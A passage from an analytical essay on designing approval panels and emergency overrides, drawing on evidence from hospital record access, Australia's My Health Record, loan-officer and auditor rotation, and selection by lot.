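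Hystad also gives counts of 54,096 for the general exception and 67 for the strict emergency one. Hystad calls these uses, but they are more likely numbers of patients' records, because the percentages and counts don't fit a single total. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes Norwegian figures showing that staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 records. Either way, staff used the general exception routinely and the emergency one rarely.

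Strict emergency access typically requires a reason and a password, opens only part of the record at a time, and expires. These obstacles may have reduced its use, but the comparison can't show by how much, because staff who weren't facing an emergency had an easier option.

At Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, about 15% of the documents that staff opened involved the general exception. A third of the most frequent users didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Of the 17 heavy users researchers interviewed, about half found the step irritating and the others said you get used to it.

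Much of this use arose because the rules followed departments while patients moved between them. Making exceptions harder to use doesn't fix that. After staff complained that exceptions were cumbersome in the access system Sørlandet hospital introduced in 2012, the hospital gave them wider ordinary access than it had originally wanted. An organisation could weaken its approval panel in the same way, by moving more and more actions out of the panel's control because the override annoys people.

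Automated medicine cabinets in hospitals create similar pressure. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides that let nurses take medicines before a pharmacist has checked the order. Queues and confusion about the rules contribute to these overrides. The review mentions writing prescriptions on time as one way to reduce them.

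### Australian clinics that didn't know they had used it

More recent data come from My Health Record, Australia's national system of patient records. Patients can lock all or part of a record with a code, and staff can override the lock in an emergency. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* quotes the national audit office's finding that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% were used as intended.

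Nexus Decode's *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) explains that the 8.2% were the overrides on records with a lock. Only about 0.1% of records had a code restricting access to the whole record. In most cases, then, staff used the override on records that had no lock, which suggests confusion more than malicious snooping.

The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, later surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had used the override in 2022. In its report, *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of respondents said their organisation had not used it that year. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 whose policy was to record each override, almost half didn't keep the records. The regulator could discover all this because every override automatically notifies the national agency that runs the system.

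### One believer instead of three

An override helps a persuader mainly because it can reduce the number of people to convince from three to one. Frequent overrides help further, because staff who override a control every day won't hesitate to do it once more, and a harmful override is hard to spot among thousands of harmless ones.

Suppose a message claims that disaster will follow unless someone acts at once, and each recipient has an independent 2% chance of believing it. The table shows how the risk depends on who can authorise the action.

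| Who can authorise the action | Chance that the message succeeds |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 60 people in the pool | 70% |
| Either of two duty officers | 4% |
| Two duty officers acting together | 0.04% |
| Three members of a panel of five | 0.008% |

A message that would almost never sway a panel will probably convince at least one of 60 people. Urgency also makes each person easier to convince, because it leaves no time to call the supplier or check a second display and makes refusing feel dangerous.

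Requiring two officers looks like a good compromise if they judge the alarm independently, and the 0.04% figure depends on that condition. One of them should therefore confirm the emergency without relying on the control-room screen, for example by calling someone standing beside the machine.

### Safeguards for an override

Limiting what an override can do is the most dependable protection because it works even if the person using it believes the persuader completely. Australia's emergency access opens restricted documents but not ones the patient has deleted. An organisation could let a duty officer release one dose of an antidote without letting her open the whole store. The drawback is that nobody can list every emergency in advance.

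Automatic expiry prevents a single emergency from giving someone permanent access. In Australia, emergency access ends after five days, according to the OAIC (2024). But expiry offers almost no protection against irreversible actions, because someone can copy a record or make a payment within the first minute.

Ferreira (2013) describes systems that alert a responsible person as soon as someone uses an override, so that someone can investigate. In the Australian survey, many clinics did not know what their own staff had done, so the alert should be automatic and go outside the organisation or department concerned. Although the national agency asked providers to explain each use, ANAO, the audit office, still couldn't be sure that every use had respected patients' privacy. To prevent harm, the recipient of an alert also needs the power to stop the action and enough time to use it. A ten-minute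 delay before the override takes effect might provide that time, though some emergencies can't wait.

The size of the log largely determines whether a later review is useful. Reviewers who could read 100 cases a month would cover all 67 of the strict Norwegian cases, but only about one in 540 of the others. Software can narrow the search. In a pilot at Oslo's university hospital, a program scored about 7.3 million record openings and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up 29 of those. The program looked for unusual patterns, so it would probably miss a doctor persuaded to make one ordinary-looking override.

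Choosing reviewers at random from people who weren't involved would stop the person under review from picking friendly ones, though none of the hospital studies tested this. The same message may have swayed some of the reviewers, so they should start with a question they can answer without relying on anyone's judgement under pressure, such as whether the tank was really overheating.

Logging and review can also discourage legitimate access. In a Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading information they professionally should have read. An organisation should make clear that it won't punish an honest mistake in a real emergency.

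The last option is an override that can only stop an action. A deceived officer could halt a shipment of dangerous material but couldn't send one. An attack on Drift, a cryptocurrency trading project, illustrates the difference. In April 2026 an attacker took over the administrative powers of Drift's Security Council, and the project lost about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to exploited human trust. SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift's $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community* reports that Drift afterwards froze all its remaining functions. An attacker able to trigger only that freeze would have disrupted Drift but couldn't have taken the money.

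But stopping isn't always safe. It could cut off a hospital's electricity or a chemical plant's cooling, and some attackers want exactly that. Doctors also need overrides that grant access, so a power to stop would be useless to them. Where a pause is safe, almost anyone could have the power to order one, but the 70% in the table then becomes the chance of a false stop. If each stop expired after a day unless a panel renewed it, one mistaken person could cause a delay but not a permanent shutdown.

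## What rotation and random selection cost in speed, expertise and accountability

People who can't get approval in time look for ways around it, as hospital staff did with overrides, so a slow panel may protect very little. A panel's speed depends largely on how many members have to answer.

### Waiting for the last vote

Suppose each of five approvers has an independent 80% chance of answering before the deadline, and everyone who answers votes for a good request. There is a 94% chance that at least three votes arrive in time, but only a 33% chance that all five do. The table compares this delay with the protection that comes with it when an attacker has swayed 18 of the 60 people in the pool. It assumes that swayed approvers always answer in time, because the attacker can remind them.

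| Votes needed out of five | Good requests approved in time | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 94% | 15% |
| Four | 74% | 2.5% |
| Five | 33% | 0.16% |

Raising the threshold from three approvals to four delays another 205 of every 1,000 good requests and cuts the chance of approving each harmful one by about 13 percentage points. If the organisation receives one harmful request for every 1,000 good ones, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if a harmful approval does more damage than about 1,600 delays. A release of dangerous material could plausibly do that much damage, but an office purchase probably would not.

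Standby members greatly improve this trade-off. The organisation could draw two along with the panel and call on them, in order, when a member misses a first deadline. If each standby also has an 80% chance of answering in time, four votes will arrive 97% of the time instead of 74%. The risk rises from 2.5% to 4.3%, because a swayed standby sometimes replaces an honest member who was away. This is still faster and safer than requiring three votes without standbys. But if all seven people may vote and any four yes votes are enough, the risk is 11%.

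A missing vote should count as a no. If a majority of those who answer can decide, two swayed members will outvote three honest ones 10% of the time, and more often if the attacker submits the request just before a holiday. Members also tend to be away at the same time during holidays, so some standbys should work in another office or country.

Seats that only one person can fill are the slowest. If one named person from each of two rival parties must consent, the chance that both answer in time is 64%. Giving each a deputy from the same party raises this to 92%. A sealed vote followed by a discussion and a second vote also takes longer. Even with a threshold of three, the chance that both rounds get enough votes in time is only 89% if absences in the two rounds are unrelated.

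In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study secure communication, had to rerun an election because its rules required all three trustees to take part in decrypting the result. Each trustee held part of the key, and the rule was meant to stop any two from colluding, according to the statement quoted by Schneier in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could count the votes. The second vote closed on 20 December, more than a month after the first, according to IACR (2025). The association will now require only two of the three parts, NDTV reported.

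If each of three trustees has an independent 2% chance of losing their key, a rule that requires all three keys fails 5.9% of the time, and a rule that requires two fails 0.12% of the time. But requiring only two keys lets two dishonest trustees collude. If each trustee has an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, the risk of that is also 0.12%, compared with 0.0008% when all three keys are required.

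### Loans that outlast the officer

Rotation also affects how well people do the work. *Costs of Job Rotation*, by Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, covers 44 loan officers at 14 rural branches of an Indian bank that moved officers after about three years. Farmers repaid the bank's crop loans in a single payment after exactly one year, so a loan made in an officer's third year usually fell due under her successor.

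Farmers defaulted on 63% of all the loans, meaning they missed the due date. Loans from an officer's last six months were 10 percentage points more likely to default than her earlier ones. The difference was 18 points for loans from her last three months and 22 points for loans from her last month.

Bhowal and colleagues think both officers made less effort because the bank couldn't tell which of them to blame for a default. The farmers kept no accounts and filed no tax returns, so an officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest and whether relatives would help in a bad year. Nobody could check that judgement afterwards.

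Two further results support this explanation. Some officers stayed longer than planned and collected loans they had expected to leave to a successor. Those loans were still about 15 percentage points more likely to default than loans the officers had never expected to hand over. No successor had handled them, so the most likely cause is that the officers had chosen the borrowers less carefully. Towards the end of their terms, however, officers lent less often to farmers who had defaulted before, which was the one thing a successor could look up. The Argentine bank where rotation improved officers' reports had documents on its borrowers, which may be why its results were so different.

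The borrowers paid too. New officers took about five weeks longer to make another loan to farmers who had borrowed from their predecessors.

This evidence comes from one bank, but 36 of the 44 officers had higher default rates on the loans they handed over. A panel drawn afresh for each request might have an extreme form of the same problem, because every approver has moved on before the consequences appear, and each can blame the four others who voted. An organisation could reduce the problem by calling the original approvers back a year later to explain how the decision turned out.

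### What a successor doesn't know

Even a conscientious successor starts out knowing less than their predecessor. *Do Relationships Matter?* (Drexler and Schoar, 2014) studied small businesses that borrowed from BancoEstado in Chile and temporarily or permanently lost their loan officer. While the officer was away, a client's chance of getting a new loan in a given period fell from 6.0% to 4.8%, and clients in good standing were about a fifth more likely to fall behind on their payments. Only 11% of the clients whom the replacement turned down got a loan elsewhere.

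The damage depended on why the officer left. When officers fell seriously ill, they had no chance to brief anyone, and their clients got fewer loans. When officers resigned, their clients' access to loans did not fall. Those officers usually gave a few weeks' notice and had a reputation to protect in a small industry, so they had the time and a reason to brief a replacement. Officers about to go on maternity leave seem to have arranged loans for clients before they left.

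Planned rotation should therefore cost less than sudden departures. *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025) found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover were less profitable and had smaller buffers against losses, but that turnover included people who left without warning.

A swayed approver who briefs her successor will sincerely pass on whatever the persuader told her, a drawback of thorough handovers that lenders don't face. The successor should therefore read the documents and form a view of the pending requests before hearing the predecessor's.

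### Changing the auditor or the audit firm

Auditors have argued about rotation for decades. They check a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, but the company pays them. Supporters of rotation say that a long relationship makes auditors too trusting and too dependent on the client's fees, and that a newcomer notices things the old auditor had stopped checking. Opponents say that newcomers miss errors because they don't yet understand the business, and that auditors put less effort into learning about a client they will soon lose.

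*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) describes how countries have set different rules on rotating auditors. The United States has rotated the partner in charge of an audit since 1978 and cut the limit from seven years to five after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It has never required companies to change the whole audit firm. In 2003 the congressional audit office, GAO, advised against such a requirement for the time being because of the cost and the loss of knowledge. The audit regulator, the PCAOB, raised the idea again in 2011, and most of the 684 letters it received opposed it. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring companies to change audit firms.

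Since June 2016, the European Union has required banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit partner after at most seven years and their audit firm after ten. They can keep the firm for up to 20 years if they invite competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit them jointly, according to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014).

Research hasn't settled whether mandatory auditor rotation is worthwhile. Of the 128 studies in Florio's review, 43 favoured it, 41 opposed it, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed. This count weights weak and strong studies equally, and 52 of the 80 studies that looked only at firm rotation came from countries that had never required it. Many of those compared long and short auditor-client relationships instead, which is misleading if companies keep the auditors who suit them.

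*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, used much better data on partners, taken from the American regulator's files for 2008 to 2014. The sample included 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. The study found no sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Audit hours rose after a change while fees fell, so the audit firms seem to have absorbed the cost. Some firms had the next partner shadow the old one. An earlier version of the study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), reports that changing the firm, or changing the partner ahead of schedule, was more disruptive.

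Changing the audit firm may also achieve more than changing the partner. *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined the issues that auditors in 29 European countries highlighted in their reports between 2018 and 2022. The list of issues changed considerably when a new firm took over, but only a little when a new partner did. The new lists weren't necessarily better, but the finding fits the idea that people from the same institution tend to look in the same places. An organisation that rotates approvers within one department may therefore lose expertise without gaining a different point of view.

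### A specialist's seat in a lottery

A lottery can also miss the people who understand the subject. If 12 of the 60 approvers can follow a technical request, a random panel of five will include none of them 31% of the time. *Lot and Democratic Representation*, by Zakaras, notes that even the Athenians, who filled most offices by lot, elected their generals and financial administrators because those posts needed special expertise.

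The organisation could reserve one seat for a specialist and draw the other four members from the remaining 48 people. If those four judge the evidence for themselves, an attacker who doesn't know the result of the draw must sway 30 people for an even chance of a majority, as before. But if they simply follow the specialist, swaying six of the 12 specialists gives the same chance. The specialist should therefore explain the evidence and answer questions, and the others should be able to say in their own words why they agreed.

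### Approvers whom nobody can vote out

People chosen by lot can't be voted out. *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) argues that this makes them easier to capture. The paper is about legislatures, but much of its argument applies to approvers. A politician who wants to keep her seat can sell only so many favours before voters notice. Someone chosen by lot will leave office however she behaves, so the best way to profit from her position may be to help a company known for later hiring officials who help it, even if it never makes an explicit offer.

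Landa and Pevnick add that newcomers depend on permanent staff for information, which gives the staff power over them. Longer terms would reduce this dependence but give outsiders more time to build relationships. Harsh penalties for misconduct would discourage people from serving, and those who still agreed might be unusual. Landa and Pevnick also expect interest groups to try to persuade the public in advance, since anyone might be drawn.

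Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that selection by lot can make capture harder. A company can legally influence regulators and politicians with the prospect of a job or a promotion. An ordinary citizen who serves for a few days has no such career to advance, so the company would have to resort to bribes or threats, which are easier to police.

Bagg accepts much of the case against legislatures chosen by lot. Making laws is so open-ended that members would need years of training, and whoever trained them would gain great influence. But he argues that randomly chosen citizens can answer a narrow question, such as whether an official favoured a company at the public's expense, after hearing advocates for both sides. An approval panel's yes-or-no decision is closer to this than to legislation, especially if someone must argue against each request.

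Which side is right about rewards depends on who the approvers are. An organisation that draws approvers from its own staff doesn't get the full benefit that Bagg describes, because their managers can promote them. A manager who wants a project to go ahead should therefore never learn how a subordinate voted. But the organisation can make service part of the job, which weakens the objection that penalties or scrutiny would deter people from serving.

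People can also be held accountable without the threat of losing office. Vandamme, in *Citizens’ assemblies and accountability*, points out that accountability originally meant having to explain and justify one's actions. People chosen by lot can do that, and another randomly chosen jury can review their conduct, much as Athenian citizens drawn by lot audited some outgoing officials. *Democratic accountability, part 2* (2014), an essay on a blog about selection by lot, argues that electoral accountability amounts to little more than the possibility of re-election. Vandamme agrees that voters often know little about what their representatives do, but thinks elections still deter some misconduct.

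Reviewers need to look at refusals as well as approvals. If an approver can get into trouble only for saying yes, she is safest refusing a request she thinks has a 2% chance of causing harm, even when it would do a lot of good. Reviewers should also judge whether she checked the facts, since a careful approver will sometimes be unlucky.

Recorded reasons are useful even when every approver was sincere. If three approvers who never spoke to each other cite the same false statistic, the organisation has found a common source and can check which other requests it influenced.

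### Secret before the vote and answerable after it

A secret panel is hard to approach, but nobody can question members they can't identify. Vandamme describes this as a trade-off between accountability and independence, because public scrutiny exposes members to pressure. Scrutiny can also shrink the pool of people willing to serve. He cites a finding that 40% of Americans say they fear speaking in front of an audience, and many of them would avoid a job that required defending their votes in public.

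The simplest compromise is to release the names after the vote. *Making Sortition Accountable* (2025), a discussion on the same blog, includes a similar proposal for jurors who decide on policies. But this doesn't stop an attacker who makes an offer to everyone who might be selected. Suppose the organisation publishes each approver's vote a week after the decision. The attacker can promise each of the 60 people $10,000 if they serve on the panel and vote yes, then check the published record to see whom to pay. The attacker could also use the record to punish those who voted no. An offer to 60 people is likely to reach someone who reports it, but a vague hint about future jobs might not alarm anyone.

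An organisation could avoid this by publishing the panel's reasons without names, and giving the names and individual votes only to a few reviewers outside the panel. Vandamme mentions a similar proposal for legislatures chosen by lot, in which the assembly explains its decisions collectively but members vote by secret ballot. The reviewers could question an approver, but she could not prove to an outsider how she had voted. The public would have to trust the reviewers, who should therefore serve short terms and publish how many decisions they examined and what they found.

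### The three costs compared

In the table, "measured" means researchers or public records have documented the drawback, but only in settings other than panels that approve dangerous actions. "Calculated" means it follows from the assumptions of the 60-person example. The remaining entries are judgements.

| Design | Speed | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate institutions | Slow if only one person can fill each seat (calculated) | Outsiders must learn the business, and changing audit firms is disruptive (measured) | Each institution can blame the others (judgement) |
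| Rival pairing | One side can block a decision, as in Cochise County (measured) | Small loss if both sides nominate qualified people (judgement) | Members answer to their own side, which may reward obstruction (judgement) |
| Rotation | Auditors needed more hours after a change of partner (measured) | Worse loans before a handover at one Indian bank, but no clear effect on US audits (measured) | Hard to assign blame when a decision outlasts the term (judgement, supported by the Indian data) |
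| Random draw | Small delay if standbys are ready (calculated) | No specialist on 31% of panels unless one has a reserved seat (calculated) | No office to lose, so reviews and recorded reasons matter more (judgement) |
| Isolation | A second round of voting cuts on-time decisions from 94% to 89% (calculated) | Approvers can't consult colleagues before the first vote (judgement) | Secrecy hides who decided unless reviewers get the names (judgement) |

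Rotation's drawbacks have been measured partly because banks and audit regulators keep detailed records, so the table doesn't show that rotation has the greatest drawbacks of any design. An organisation could fill some of the gaps in the evidence with little effort by logging how long each approver takes to answer, how often a panel lacks a specialist, and how many good requests miss their deadline.
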